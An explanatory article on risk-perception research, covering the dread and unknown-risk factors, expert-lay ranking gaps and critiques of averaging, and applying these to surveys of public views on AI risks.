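# Dread, Unknown Risk and Public Reactions to Maps of AI Risk

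## What do "dread" and "unknown" risk mean?

Risk perception is the branch of psychology that studies how people judge hazards. It took shape in the 1970s, when American researchers noticed that the public and professional risk analysts ranked the risks of the same technologies very differently. They traced much of the disagreement to two dimensions. *Dread risk* is high for hazards that people see as uncontrollable, catastrophic, deadly, frightening at gut level and unfair in who gains and who suffers. *Unknown risk* is high for hazards that people see as new, impossible to observe, slow to take effect and poorly understood by science or by those exposed.

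Researchers developed both terms by studying hazards such as pesticides, X-rays and nuclear reactors. The terms matter for artificial intelligence because specialists often use charts that rank its possible harms by likelihood and severity, and a reader who means something else by "risk" may find such a chart irrelevant.

### Expected harm

Behind a ranking by likelihood and severity stands a simple quantity, expected harm: the size of each possible harm multiplied by its probability, summed over all outcomes. In symbols,

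E = p₁h₁ + p₂h₂ + … + pₙhₙ

where each p is the probability that an outcome occurs in a given period and each h is the harm it would do, often a number of deaths.

Suppose a stretch of road kills ten people every year, in ten separate crashes, while a dam above a town has a one-in-a-thousand chance each year of bursting and drowning 10,000 people. The expected harm is 10 deaths a year for both, since 0.001 × 10,000 is 10. Anyone who ranks hazards by expected harm has to rank the two equally, though living beside them would feel quite different. Over a century, there is about a 90% chance that the dam kills nobody and a 10% chance that it destroys the town in an afternoon. Expected harm also leaves out whether the victims chose the risk, whether they could have protected themselves, and how far anyone should trust the one-in-a-thousand figure.

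### Starr's question

In 1969 the engineer Chauncey Starr tried to answer the question "How safe is safe enough?" by studying behaviour. As Slovic, Fischhoff and Lichtenstein recount in *The Psychometric Study of Risk Perception*, he assumed that society had already reached a nearly optimal balance of risk and benefit by trial and error, so accident and economic statistics would reveal how much risk people accept. From data on several common industries and activities, he concluded that acceptable risk grows with roughly the cube of the benefit, so an activity that brings twice the benefit may carry eight times the risk. He also concluded that, for the same benefit, people accept about 1,000 times more risk from something they choose, such as skiing, than from something imposed on them, such as food preservatives.

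Otway and Cohen note in *Revealed Preferences* that the alternative to inferring preferences from the records is to survey people. In 1978, Baruch Fischhoff, Paul Slovic, Sarah Lichtenstein and two colleagues surveyed 76 people from the Oregon League of Women Voters, a civic organisation. The answers gave Starr's assumption little support. Participants wanted the activity made safer in half of their judgments and called its present risk acceptable in only 40%. They saw hardly any relation between an activity's risk and its benefit.

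They did agree with Starr that somewhat more risk was tolerable from activities they thought more beneficial. But voluntariness was only one of several qualities that seemed to affect how much risk people would accept, along with familiarity, control, the potential for catastrophe, fairness and the state of knowledge. The researchers needed a way to find out how these qualities were related.

### From ratings to a map

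In the psychometric paradigm, people rate many hazards on many scales, and researchers analyze the ratings statistically to find underlying dimensions. Fox-Glassman and Weber (2016), in *What makes risk acceptable?*, repeated a 1978 survey that used this method, with nearly the same instructions.

The method starts with a list of activities and technologies. The original list had 30, including swimming, food colouring, handguns and nuclear power. Participants consider the risk of dying from each item for everyone it affects, which for electricity includes the miners who dig the coal. They sort the items from least to most risky, give the least risky a 10 and rate the others relative to it, so a 20 means twice as risky and a 200 means twenty times as risky. Each number is the item's perceived risk.

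The participant then rates every item from 1 to 7 on nine further scales:

- whether people take the risk on voluntarily
- whether death comes at once or later
- how well the people exposed understand the risk
- how well science understands it
- whether skill or care can keep a person safe
- whether the risk is new or old
- whether it kills people one at a time or in large numbers
- whether people have learned to live with it calmly or dread it
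- how likely a mishap is to be fatal

The researchers average each item's ratings over all participants, which gives every hazard a profile. In Fox-Glassman and Weber's 2013 survey, nuclear power scored 5.3 for dread, 6.0 for killing in large numbers and 5.7 for fatality. X-rays, another radiation technology, scored 2.5, 2.0 and 3.2. Their scores for how well science understands the risk were almost the same, at 2.5 for nuclear power and 2.3 for X-rays.

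Nine scales make 36 pairs, and many of the pairs move together. A correlation measures how closely: it runs from −1 to 1, and 0 means no linear relation. Hazards with high dread ratings also had high ratings for fatality (a correlation of .75) and for killing in large numbers (.68). Hazards that participants thought new were also the ones they thought poorly understood by the people exposed (.86). Dread and scientific understanding had only a weak relation (.27). So the nine scales fall roughly into two bundles, and factor analysis, a method for reducing many correlated ratings to a few dimensions, makes this exact. It approximates each average rating with two scores per hazard:

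rating of hazard h on scale j ≈ aⱼ × Dₕ + bⱼ × Uₕ

Each scale is first adjusted to a common average and spread. Dₕ and Uₕ are the hazard's positions on the two factors, and the weights aⱼ and bⱼ tie scale j to each factor. A computer finds the positions and weights that reproduce as much of the variation as possible. In *Rating the Risks* (1979), Slovic, Fischhoff and Lichtenstein then rotated the axes so that each scale lay, as far as possible, close to only one axis. The last step is to plot each hazard as a point, with D along one axis and U along the other.

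Researchers chose the names "dread" and "unknown" by looking at which scales carried heavy weights on each factor and picking a word that fit. The scales grouped under each factor vary somewhat between studies. In 1978, involuntary exposure was part of the unknown factor. In later work with more scales, lack of control was part of dread, and in the 2013 ratings both involuntary exposure and lack of control contributed more to dread than they had in 1978. The factors also depend on which scales researchers include. When Earle and Lindell asked open-ended questions about hazardous industrial plants, their respondents never mentioned future generations, though people do express concern about them when a questionnaire has a scale for it.

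### The map of 81 hazards

The best-known version is in Slovic's *Perception of risk*, published in *Science* in 1987. It plots 81 hazards based on 18 characteristics (twice the number used in 1978). Dread risk combines lack of control, a feeling of dread, catastrophic potential, fatal consequences and an unfair distribution of risks and benefits. Unknown risk combines being unobservable, new, delayed in effect, and unknown to science and to the people exposed.

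The hazards in the corners of the map best illustrate the two dimensions. Nuclear reactor accidents, radioactive waste and DNA technology are high on both. Microwave ovens, water chlorination and oral contraceptives are high on unknown risk and low on dread. People saw them as unfamiliar or slow-acting but didn't picture a disaster. Nerve gas, large dams and coal mining are high on dread and low on unknown risk. Bicycles and power mowers are low on both, and so are cars, which kill far more people than most of the dreaded hazards.

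The two-factor pattern held when Slovic and colleagues compared lay people with experts, and when they split nuclear power into items such as waste transport, uranium mining and reactor accidents. In several studies they also found a weaker third factor, the number of people exposed, which later researchers have used much less.

Dread was the most important dimension for lay people. The higher a hazard scored on it, the riskier they judged it, and the more they wanted its risk reduced and strictly regulated. When the three researchers reanalyzed ratings of 30 hazards, they found that perceived risk correlated .68 with dread and .71 with the likelihood that a mishap would be fatal, but only .24 with scientific knowledge and .05 with familiarity. These correlations are between average ratings for each hazard, and how much the factors explain beyond that is disputed.

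Fox-Glassman and Weber repeated the study with 75 Americans recruited online. The order of the 30 items by perceived risk had hardly changed (the two rankings correlated at .83), and the same two factors emerged, with dread more influential than before. Average dread across the items stayed at 2.8 on the seven-point scale, but the average for scientific ignorance fell from 3.0 to 2.4. Participants also saw the hazards as older and better understood by the people exposed. These changes make sense for technologies that had been around for another 35 years, and they suggest that a hazard can move down the unknown axis simply by ageing.

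In 1978, people wanted larger risk reductions for activities they judged riskier, with correlations of .66 and .75 in the two halves of the sample. This finding did not repeat in 2013, when the correlations were .19 and .25. Handguns had the highest perceived risk of all, yet participants on average thought that risk was about acceptable. The samples differed, so the cause is unclear, but judging an activity risky seems less closely tied to wanting its risk reduced than the early work implied.

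### The same 30 hazards, ranked by four groups

*Rating the Risks* is also the source of the comparison that made the field famous. Four groups ranked the 30 items by risk: members of the League of Women Voters and their spouses, college students, members of the Active Club (a business and professional group), and experts. The table shows some of the rankings, with 1 as the riskiest.

| Activity or technology | Experts | League of Women Voters | Students | Active Club |
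|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear power | 20 | 1 | 1 | 8 |
| Motor vehicles | 1 | 2 | 5 | 3 |
| Handguns | 4 | 3 | 2 | 1 |
| Smoking | 2 | 4 | 3 | 4 |
| Police work | 17 | 8 | 8 | 7 |
| Pesticides | 8 | 9 | 4 | 15 |
| Mountain climbing | 29 | 15 | 22 | 12 |
| Swimming | 10 | 19 | 30 | 17 |
| X-rays | 7 | 22 | 17 | 24 |

The large gap between lay people and experts on nuclear power gets the attention, but lay groups also differed from each other. The business people in the Active Club ranked nuclear power eighth and pesticides fifteenth, while the students ranked them first and fourth. All the groups ranked smoking, handguns and motor vehicles near the top. X-rays contrast most clearly with nuclear power. Both expose people to radiation, but lay people ranked nuclear power as riskier than experts did and X-rays as less risky.

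The researchers found technical estimates of annual deaths for 25 of the 30 items and compared them with each group's ratings. The experts' ratings correlated .92 with the death figures, high enough to conclude that by "risk" they meant yearly deaths. The lay groups' ratings correlated between .50 and .62. The experts' ratings were unrelated to any of the nine qualities, including dread. For the League members and students, dread, likely fatality, and their own estimates of deaths in a normal year and in a disastrous year together predicted the risk ratings with a correlation of .95.

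Lay people's not knowing how many people die from each cause is only part of the explanation. *Facts vs. Fears* (Slovic, Fischhoff and Lichtenstein, 1980) reports studies in which students and League members estimated the yearly toll of 41 causes of death. People mostly knew which causes were common and which were rare, but they overestimated the rare ones and underestimated the common ones. They thought accidents killed about as many people as diseases, when diseases killed some 15 times as many. Their estimates also depended on the figure they heard first. People told that electrocution kills 1,000 Americans a year gave lower figures for most causes, in some cases by a factor of five, than people told that car accidents kill 50,000.

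Lay people's estimates of annual deaths from the technologies on the list were again reasonably close to the technical estimates. When asked about "risk", they gave answers that differed from both their own death estimates and the experts'. They knew roughly how many deaths each technology caused, but they also counted other things as part of risk.

*Rating the Risks* attributes much or all of the gap between nuclear power's death toll and its perceived risk to fear of catastrophe. The researchers asked people how many deaths they expected in an average year, and what to multiply that number by for a disastrous year. For almost 40% of respondents, the two answers implied more than 10,000 deaths from nuclear power in a disastrous year, and for more than a quarter they implied 100,000 or more. The Reactor Safety Study, the American government's main assessment at the time, estimated that the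 worst credible accident would cause 3,300 prompt deaths, with odds of about 2,000,000 to 1 against its happening in a given year with 100 reactors running. Few of the other 29 items have much potential for disaster, so fear of catastrophe explains little about the rest of the list.

The official figure was itself uncertain. A committee that reviewed the Reactor Safety Study in 1978 wrote that it was "certain that the error bands are understated" but could not say by how much. This doesn't support the public's estimate of a hundred thousand deaths, but it does mean that the gap between that estimate and the official figure isn't a precise measure of the public's error.

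If experts and lay people mean different things by "risk", more facts about yearly deaths will settle only part of their disagreement. This point also underlies Slovic's warnings about comparing risks by such figures. Fischhoff, Watson and Hope tried a wider definition. They built an index for energy technologies, R = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + …, in which each x is a component of risk and each w is its weight. The components included deaths among workers, deaths among the public, illness, dread risk and unknown risk. Which technology came out riskiest depended on the weights, and they argued that choosing the weights is a political act on which scientists have no special authority. An index that counts only deaths also reflects a choice of weights, since it sets all the others to zero.

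### Accidents as signals

The two factors also help explain how societies react to accidents. Some analysts had tried to improve on expected deaths by giving large accidents extra weight, making the social cost of an accident that kills N people proportional to N^α, with α above 1. With α = 1.25, the invented road still scores 10 a year (ten accidents, one death each), while the invented dam scores 0.001 × 10,000^1.25, which is 100. The dam now scores ten times higher than the road, which may be closer to how people feel about it.

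Formulas of this kind cannot explain the impact of the 1979 reactor failure at Three Mile Island, a nuclear plant in Pennsylvania. The accident killed nobody at the time, and analysts expected few if any later cancer deaths. With N at or near zero, any power of N is small too. Yet the accident led to stricter regulation, higher construction costs and reduced operation of reactors worldwide, which together cost far more than the direct damage.

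Slovic and colleagues proposed that people had seen the accident as a warning. Signal potential is the degree to which people take an accident as a sign that similar or worse ones may follow. A steering failure that kills three people in a new model of car has more signal potential than a bus skidding on ice and killing 27, because other cars of that model may have the same fault, while people learn nothing new about buses from the skid.

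They first tested the idea on 21 women, who rated ten imaginary accidents. Five had familiar causes, and some of these were very deadly, such as a meteorite that hits a stadium and kills 4,000. The other five hinted that something was out of control, like a partial meltdown that kills one person or a mysterious illness among workers in a DNA laboratory. The women's ratings of the suffering and grief rose with the number of deaths. Their ratings of how worried they would be, how many people should hear about the accident and how much effort should go into preventing another rose with how informative the accident was, and were unrelated to the number of deaths.

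In a second test, 78 university students rated how strong a warning an accident with one or two deaths would be for each of 30 hazards from all four corners of the factor map. These ratings of signal potential correlated .58 with the dread factor, .71 with the unknown factor and .92 with the two combined, so together the factors account for about 85% of the variation between hazards. Unknown risk matters more here than in ratings of riskiness, as one would expect if people are alarmed to learn that nobody fully understands the hazard. Signal potential also correlated .94 with how serious the students thought such an accident would be, but the same students gave both ratings and may have been making nearly the same judgment twice.

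These were reactions to hypothetical accidents. When a real accident happens, people's existing opinions affect what they think it shows. Slovic and colleagues observed that some people took the Three Mile Island accident as proof that a catastrophic meltdown could happen, while others saw that the safety and containment systems had held and became more confident in reactors.

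## Where do lay people place AI on these scales?

Few researchers have asked people to rate AI on these scales. In theory, AI could belong in the corner of the map that holds nuclear reactor accidents and DNA technology, because it is new, few people can see how it works, and much of the public argument about it concerns loss of control. *Latent Profiles of AI Risk Perception* (2026), a paper about a national survey of American adults, describes AI as "prototypically high in novelty and low in perceived controllability". That description rests on the theory, and the existing ratings only partly fit it.

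Researchers can ask people to rate AI as one hazard, as the 1978 questionnaire did with nuclear power, or to rate separate risks such as job losses, AI-written scams and systems that nobody can switch off. Slovic's team took the second approach when they split nuclear power into its parts. A single rating for "AI" averages over whatever each respondent had in mind. An expected-harm map, a chart that places or ranks risks by likelihood and severity, shows separate risks, so comparing lay views with it requires ratings of separate risks.

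### Generative AI as a single hazard

In April 2025, Carbone, Marcatto and colleagues surveyed 300 Italian workers for *Perceiving Digital Threats and Artificial Intelligence* (2025). All of them used digital tools at work, and about half worked in IT. They rated seven digital hazards, including generative AI, which the questionnaire defined as AI that can produce original text, images or videos, with ChatGPT and Gemini as examples.

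Participants rated how risky each hazard was from 1 to 7, then rated it on nine further scales. The researchers averaged five of these into a dread score: whether the harm is uncontrollable, how many people face the risk, whether it is common or terrifying, whether it can kill, and whether people take it on involuntarily. They averaged the other four into an unknown score: whether the harm is delayed, whether the risk is new, how little workers know about it, and how little experts know about it.

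This measure of dread covers less than Slovic's. It has no scale for catastrophic potential or unfairness, and it includes the number of people who face the risk, which he had treated as a third factor. The dread score therefore does not show how these workers would have rated an AI catastrophe, the possibility that worries many specialists.

The table gives the average ratings. The last two columns show how closely people's overall risk ratings followed their dread and unknown scores for the same hazard.

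| Hazard | Perceived risk | Dread risk | Unknown risk | Correlation of risk with dread | Correlation of risk with unknown |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Online credential theft | 6.34 | 4.47 | 2.89 | .30 | −.14 |
| Online identity theft | 6.28 | 4.60 | 3.36 | .40 | −.07 |
| Malware | 6.27 | 4.73 | 2.99 | .32 | −.17 |
| Phishing | 6.14 | 4.25 | 2.69 | .44 | −.10 |
| Sharing information on social media | 5.35 | 4.26 | 3.56 | .26 | −.04 |
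| Generative AI | 3.94 | 4.39 | 4.50 | .47 | −.05 |
| Internet browsing | 3.38 | 3.73 | 3.15 | .42 | .12 |

Generative AI had the highest unknown score of the seven hazards by almost a point, and it was the only one above the midpoint of 4. Its dread score was also above the midpoint, but three ordinary online threats scored higher. The researchers put it in the high-dread, high-unknown quadrant of their map. The evidence for "high-unknown" is good, but generative AI's dread score is close to the average for the seven hazards.

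Workers rated generative AI the second least risky item on the list, at 3.94, whereas people in the 1980s rated nuclear reactor accidents among the riskiest. Workers also disagreed about generative AI more than about any other item. The standard deviation, a measure of how widely answers spread around the average, was 1.55 for generative AI and between 0.84 and 1.32 for the others.

The correlations, which compare one worker's ratings with another's, help to explain the low rating. Workers who dreaded generative AI more also tended to call it riskier. This correlation (.47) was the strongest for any of the seven hazards, though it still accounts for only about 22% of the differences between people's risk ratings. Across the seven hazards' average scores, the correlation between dread and riskiness is stronger, at about .75. Workers who found the risks of generative AI new and poorly understood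 rated it no riskier than other workers did (−.05). The classic studies also found that riskiness went with dread and hardly at all with unfamiliarity, so a high unknown score gives little reason to expect a high risk rating.

The other items on the list probably also affected how people judged generative AI. Four of them are attacks in which somebody steals a password or infects a computer. Generative AI is a tool that many of these workers choose to use, and the definition they read mentioned no harm from it. A chatbot may well seem mild next to identity theft. The same people might have answered very differently if asked about identity thieves using AI.

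The researchers also sorted participants into four groups by their pattern of answers. The groups overlap a good deal, so their boundaries don't mean much, but generative AI had the highest unknown risk score in every group. The group that rated its own cybersecurity expertise highest had only 37 people, 78% of them IT employees. They rated unknown risk at 1.98 for phishing, 2.18 for malware and 4.07 for generative AI. Their knowledge of computers had made the older threats familiar, but it had not done the same for AI.

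A rating of AI's newness from April 2025 may already be out of date. The 2013 repeat of the original survey suggested that hazards seem less unknown as they age, and generative AI is spreading much faster than most of the technologies in that survey did. *Novel embeddings improve the prediction of risk perception* (2024) introduces another source of ratings for AI as a single hazard, the Basel Risk Norms, in which people rated 1,004 sources of risk, including AI, on nine psychometric scales.

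### Seventy-one scenarios

A single entry for AI can't show which uses of it people fear. For *Mapping Public Perception of Artificial Intelligence*, Brauner, Glawe and colleagues (2024) wrote 71 short statements about what AI will do or be within ten years, from "creates many jobs" to "destroys humanity". Their 1,100 participants matched the German population in age, gender, education and employment. Each rated 15 statements chosen at random, so about 230 people rated each statement.

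Participants used six-point scales to rate how likely each scenario was, how risky it was for them personally, how useful it was, and how positive or negative they felt about it overall, which the researchers call its value. The researchers dropped a further scale, for harm to society, because it correlated so closely with personal risk (.93). They converted the averages to a range from −100 to +100, with 0 as neutral. A likelihood of +50 therefore means a fairly firm expectation, not a 50% chance. The table shows ten of the scenarios.

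| In ten years, AI … | Likelihood | Risk | Benefit | Value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| is misused by criminals | 67.7 | 68.4 | −27.0 | −66.1 |
| supervises our private life | 55.6 | 67.1 | −27.6 | −50.6 |
| makes political decisions | −17.0 | 62.8 | −31.3 | −50.2 |
| escapes human control | 18.1 | 57.2 | −23.8 | −45.8 |
| destroys humanity | −19.8 | 42.3 | −29.4 | −43.4 |
| destroys many jobs | 45.7 | 48.7 | −13.6 | −33.5 |
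| decides on medical treatments | 29.7 | 45.9 | 5.8 | −15.1 |
| independently drives automobiles | 68.9 | 36.1 | 22.3 | 3.6 |
| carries out medical diagnoses | 47.0 | 20.9 | 32.3 | 16.0 |
| improves our health | 19.7 | 5.2 | 31.1 | 23.8 |

The average scenario scored +35 for risk, −5 for benefit and −20 for value. Only three of the 71 fell on the safe side of the risk scale: AI that is humorous, AI that makes valuable art, and AI as a conversation partner in elderly care. Sixteen scored positive for value. Some of this negativity comes from the list, which includes several alarming scenarios. In PsyPost's news report on the research, *A major new study charts the surprising ways people weigh AI's risks* (2025), the lead researcher called it an open question whether "German Angst" or the choice of topics caused the negative ratings.

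The researchers then asked what predicts a scenario's value. Across the 71 averages, with every scale in standard units, the answer was roughly

value ≈ −0.50 × risk + 0.71 × benefit

and this accounted for 96.4% of the variance in value between scenarios. Benefit had the larger weight. Participants also tended to see the riskier scenarios as less useful (a correlation of −.52), which other researchers have found for many technologies.

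The fit is this close partly because averaging 230 people's answers removes most of their disagreements. Participants also made about 75 ratings and completed several personality questionnaires in a median of under ten minutes, so a general liking or dislike for a scenario may have influenced their ratings on every scale. Brauner and colleagues say that the method captures quick judgments and reveals little about people's reasons. Their equation predicts perceived value but doesn't explain perceived risk. The survey had no scales for dread or for how well science understands a risk, so it can't show why people found some scenarios riskier than others.

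### What a likelihood axis adds

Participants' ratings of how likely a scenario was did not correlate significantly with their ratings of its risk (.15), benefit (.28) or value (.05). For example, they expected AI to supervise private life and doubted that it would make political decisions, yet they disliked the two almost equally and saw nearly the same risk in both (second and third rows of the table). An expected-harm map that used their own estimates would place the two far apart on its likelihood axis.

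The wording of the questions weakens the case that lay people ignore probability and would get no use from a chart with a likelihood axis. The same team used the 71 scenarios again in a smaller survey, and *Cultural Dimensions of AI Perception* (Brauner, Glawe and colleagues, 2024) describes the risk question as being about the risk "should the projection come true". Someone who answers that question literally leaves likelihood out on purpose, as an analyst would when estimating the severity of a dam failure before multiplying by its probability.

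The answers also don't quite fit the reading that people rated only how bad each scenario would be. In that case the destruction of humanity should have come first, but it scored 42.3 for risk, below AI that decides on hiring and dismissals (58.0) and AI that administers justice (64.6). Some participants may have marked it down because they thought it far-fetched, but they thought AI judges even less likely (−28.7) and still gave them one of the highest risk scores. The scale ran only from low risk to high risk, so each participant decided what to count as risk.

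With 71 scenarios, the result is compatible with a true correlation between likelihood and value of anywhere from about −.2 to .3. Participants who expected more of the scenarios to happen also tended to see more risk in them, though this correlation was weak (.21).

The safest inference for chart designers is that a risk's position on the likelihood axis will not predict how lay readers feel about it. Moving a risk from "unlikely" to "likely" may change what readers expect without changing how much they mind. It may still change how urgent the risk seems, which the survey didn't ask about. Participants also saw no expert probabilities, so the results can't show whether such figures would alter their ratings. Benefit may be the larger omission from a map of likelihood and severity, because it had the greatest weight in participants' overall judgments.

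### Germany and China

The smaller survey compared 52 people from Germany with 60 from China. On average, the Chinese participants saw less risk in the scenarios than the Germans did (3.5 versus 18.4) and more benefit (21.5 versus 7.1). They felt positive about the scenarios (19.7), while the Germans felt negative (−11.9). The two groups' expectations about what would happen didn't differ significantly. In the German group, benefit predicted value about twice as strongly as risk did (.72 and −.34), while in the Chinese group the two were nearly equal (.48 and −.46). Risk and benefit together explained 84% of the variation in the German group but only 63% in the Chinese group, so something else probably shaped Chinese views. The researchers suggest trust in government, which they did not measure.

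Brauner and colleagues recruited these convenience samples through their own social networks, and most participants were young and highly educated. Each group supplied only about a dozen ratings per scenario, so figures for single scenarios are very unstable. For example, all the Germans who rated "knows my secrets" gave it the lowest possible value. The German group also saw much less risk than the representative sample had (18.4 against 34.7), which shows how much the choice of participants can change the averages. The difference in overall mood between the two countries is more credible because it draws on hundreds of ratings, but it reflects the researchers' social circles more than the two national populations.

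### Who makes the decision

Few surveys of AI include a scale for dread, but several have findings relevant to one part of it, lack of control. In the large German survey, people saw much less risk in AI that carries out medical diagnoses (20.9) than in AI that decides on treatments (45.9). When the researchers asked what AI governance should focus on, 45% chose human control and supervision, while 13% chose transparency, the second most common answer.

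Kieslich, Lünich and Marcinkowski (2020) found something similar in *The Threats of Artificial Intelligence Scale (TAI)*. They asked 891 Germans how threatening AI would be if it recognised patterns, made predictions, gave recommendations or made decisions in each of three settings: medical treatment, job recruitment and lending. Participants saw little threat in medical AI that recognised an illness, predicted its course or recommended a therapy, but were more apprehensive about AI that chose the treatment by itself. They also found AI more threatening when it screened job or loan applicants than when it was used in medicine.

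People do not always see medicine as the safer setting for AI. *Artificial Intelligence in the Eyes of Society* (Gabbiadini, Durante and colleagues, 2024) mapped AI applications by their perceived social risk and social value, and Brauner and colleagues report that medical applications ranked as particularly risky there. The two German surveys suggest that results might differ partly because "medical AI" can mean a second opinion on a scan or a machine that chooses the therapy, and people react differently to the two.

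These results are not dread scores. The threat scale used by Kieslich and colleagues comes from research on how people respond to frightening messages, and their questions did not cover fatal consequences, catastrophe or fairness. But the results suggest that two AI risks an expert would group together could be far apart on the dread axis if a person makes the final decision in one case and a machine does in the other.

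### How little work there is on dread and unknown risk

*Perceptions of AI Across Sectors* (Biały, Elliot and Meckin, 2025) reviews 251 studies of public attitudes to AI published between 2011 and 2025. *A systematic literature review on risk perception of Artificial Narrow Intelligence* (2025) covers 64 studies of how people see the risks of AI systems built for particular tasks. Most of these 64 studies come from Asia and North America and deal with health, consumer behaviour or finance. The review identifies familiarity, trust and privacy as key influences on perceived risk, with gender and political orientation as confounding variables. It also finds a lack of systematic research on how people form these perceptions.

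Familiarity and unknown risk may be different things, which would explain how familiarity can be important in the review while the correlation among the Italian workers is −.05. The psychometric scales measure how people see the risks of AI, rather than how well they know the technology. Someone who uses AI every day may trust it more because it is familiar, but still think that its risks are new and that experts do not understand them.

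Most surveys that ask about AI's risks separately use scales other than dread and unknown risk. *Rethinking AI Literacy Education in Higher Education* (2026) reports only how concerned people were about 12 risks, including job displacement, security vulnerabilities and misinformation. *Implications for Governance in Public Perceptions of Societal-scale AI Risks* (2024) reports how American voters and AI experts rated 18 scenarios for likelihood and impact, the two axes of an expected-harm map. *Perception Gaps in Risk, Benefit, and Value Between Experts and Public* (2024) compares the answers of the 1,100 Germans with those of 119 experts, on the same scales as before. *Why do people resist AI-based autonomous cars?* (2025) applies Slovic's framework to a single use of AI. None of these studies places a range of AI risks on both dread and unknown scales. The two sources that do use such scales,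 the Italian survey and the Basel Risk Norms, each have only one entry for AI.

People do tell AI risks apart, as average risk scores for the German scenarios ran from −22.5 to +68.4. When the organisation Clearer Thinking asked people about 16 concerns, from job losses to plagiarism, those who worried more about one tended to worry more about the rest, and factor analysis produced one strongly dominant factor. But this is again a comparison between people. Suppose one person rates job losses 5 and plagiarism 3, and a calmer person rates them 3 and 1. The two ratings rise and fall together perfectly, yet both people think job losses are worse. A single factor of worry is therefore compatible with AI risks that differ widely in dread and in how well people think anyone understands them.

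A study that rated separate AI risks on the full set of scales couldn't assume that the ratings would form the two familiar factors. *Public health crisis as a stress test* (2026) applied nine standard scales to American views of COVID-19, mpox and the vaccines against each. Catastrophic impact, dread and fatal consequences grouped together for all four, and so did being unknown to the public and unknown to scientists. Lack of control and involuntary exposure formed a third factor for two of the four. Carbone and colleagues included both of these scales in their dread score. They found that the two-factor structure fit acceptably, but only one of their seven hazards was AI.

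## How well do the two factors predict what people judge risky?

Dread and unknown risk became well known because they seemed to predict how risky people would judge a hazard to be. Willis, DeKay and colleagues (2005), in *Aggregate, Disaggregate, and Hybrid Analyses of Ecological Risk Perceptions*, calculated from Slovic's published correlations that the two factors explained 50–61% of the differences in average riskiness between 30 hazards. In two later studies, which had more hazards and scales and a third factor for exposure, the figure was 76–79%. Critics put the share explained at about 20%. Both sides calculated correctly but compared different things, and a survey about AI can produce either kind of figure.

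### Comparing hazards and comparing people

In Carbone and colleagues' survey of Italian workers, perceived risk correlates more strongly with both factors across hazards than across individual workers. Across the average ratings of seven digital hazards, perceived risk correlates about .75 with dread and about −.56 with unknown risk. Across 300 workers' ratings of generative AI alone, the correlations are .47 and −.05.

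The hazard-level figures show whether people give higher risk ratings to the things they dread more. The individual-level figures show whether a worker who dreads generative AI more than colleagues do also rates it as riskier than they do. Predicting which entries in a chart of AI risks will alarm readers requires the hazard-level figures, while predicting which readers will be alarmed requires the individual-level ones.

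With only seven hazards, the true correlation between dread and riskiness could be anywhere from about zero to .96. Leaving out internet browsing, which scored lowest on both, cuts the observed correlation from .75 to .38. Leaving out generative AI instead raises it to .91, because generative AI, with its average dread score and low risk rating, fits the pattern worst. The correlation of −.56 for unknown risk is just as fragile. It mostly reflects generative AI, a new technology that people did not find very risky, and shrinks to −.27 without it. The individual-level correlation of .47 is based on 300 people and is much more precise, with a plausible range of about .38 to .55.

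### What averaging does

Averages usually produce higher correlations than individual ratings, for a reason that has nothing to do with risk. Think of each rating as the hazard's typical rating plus one person's deviation from it. The deviation includes real differences of opinion, careless answers and personal habits in using the scale. If people's deviations on the two scales are unrelated, the correlation across hazards is roughly

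r ≈ ρ × S / (S + N/n)

where ρ is the correlation between the hazards' typical ratings, S is how much those typical ratings vary from hazard to hazard, N is how much people deviate from them, and n is the number of people in each average.

Suppose ρ is .8 and people's deviations vary three times as much as the hazards do, so that S is 1 and N is 3. One person's ratings will show a correlation of about .8 × 1/4, or .20. The averages of 100 people's ratings will show .8 × 1/1.03, or .78. The correlation is higher because averaging cancels out most of the differences between people, even though nobody's opinion has changed.

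Slovic and colleagues found a drop of this size when they reanalyzed their own data in 1986. The correlation between average dread and average riskiness was .68, but when they calculated it across people, separately for each hazard, the mean was .19.

That reanalysis, though, both stopped averaging and switched from comparing hazards to comparing people. Willis and colleagues, whose team included Baruch Fischhoff, one of the founders of the method, argued that most critics had made the same two changes and attributed the whole drop to averaging. To separate the two changes, they asked 30 people in Pennsylvania to rate 34 environmental hazards on 17 scales, then analyzed the answers in all four possible ways. The table gives the share of the variation in each judgment that the factors explained.

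| What the analysis compared | Ratings | Overall risk | Ecological risk | Acceptability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hazards | Averaged over people | 81% | 93% | 69% |
| Hazards | One person at a time | 62% | 67% | 53% |
| People | Averaged over hazards | 66% | 52% | 59% |
| People | One hazard at a time | 48% | 49% | 33% |

Both changes lowered the figures. In *Accounting for Variation in the Explanatory Power of the Psychometric Paradigm*, Bronfman, Cifuentes and colleagues (2007) repeated the exercise in Santiago, Chile, with more traditional hazards and scales, and found that the two changes had about equally large effects.

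The Pennsylvania figures come from a small sample, and they don't measure how well dread predicts judged risk, because the factors were ecological impacts, aesthetic impacts and scientific understanding. The second row may also overstate how well the factors predict people's judgments. The researchers extracted a new set of factors from each person's own answers, and someone who rates a disliked hazard badly on every scale will look very predictable.

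In the same paper, the researchers also used the factor scores from the group averages to predict each person's own ratings of ecological risk. These scores explained 46% of the variation in a typical person's ratings, compared with 93% of the variation in the average ratings. Ecological impacts had a clearly positive effect for 22 of the 30 people, but scientific understanding had a clear effect for only six. A map of average opinion is therefore a fair guide to how one reader will rank environmental hazards, at least on the dimension that matters most to people, but a poor guide to how much weight that reader gives the other dimensions.

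### Sjöberg's critique

Lennart Sjöberg of the Stockholm School of Economics was the most persistent critic of the psychometric paradigm. His *A Discussion of the Limitations of the Psychometric and Cultural Theory Approaches* (1996) estimated that the paradigm explains about 20% of the variance in perceived risk, and called its claim to explain more a "statistical illusion" that came from using averages. His *Perceived information technology risks and attitudes* (2002) linked this mistake to the ecological fallacy, which is inferring a relation between individuals from a relation between group averages.

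Researchers mostly agree on the low figure but disagree about whether it is a failure of the theory. Willis and colleagues reviewed several studies that compared different people's ratings of the same hazard, and most had similar results. Gardner and Gould explained an average of 29% of the differences in people's risk ratings, from 14% for nuclear weapons in one American state to 46% for handguns in another. Marris and colleagues explained 24% on average across 13 hazards. A theory of why nuclear power worries people more than X-rays doesn't have to explain why one person worries about nuclear power more than a neighbour does. But Slovic's factors have often been used to explain how individuals think, and the 20% figure counts against that use.

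Sjöberg also thought the model had left out important causes. In *Factors in Risk Perception* (2000), he reported that adding a factor for "unnatural risk", or tampering with nature, improved the model considerably. In some of his data this factor accounted for the effect of dread. He also found that people's belief that science doesn't have all the answers mattered more than their distrust of experts or organisations. Neither idea appears among the nine standard scales, and both could plausibly matter for AI, since people may object to machines imitating humans or doubt that anyone can foresee what such systems will do.

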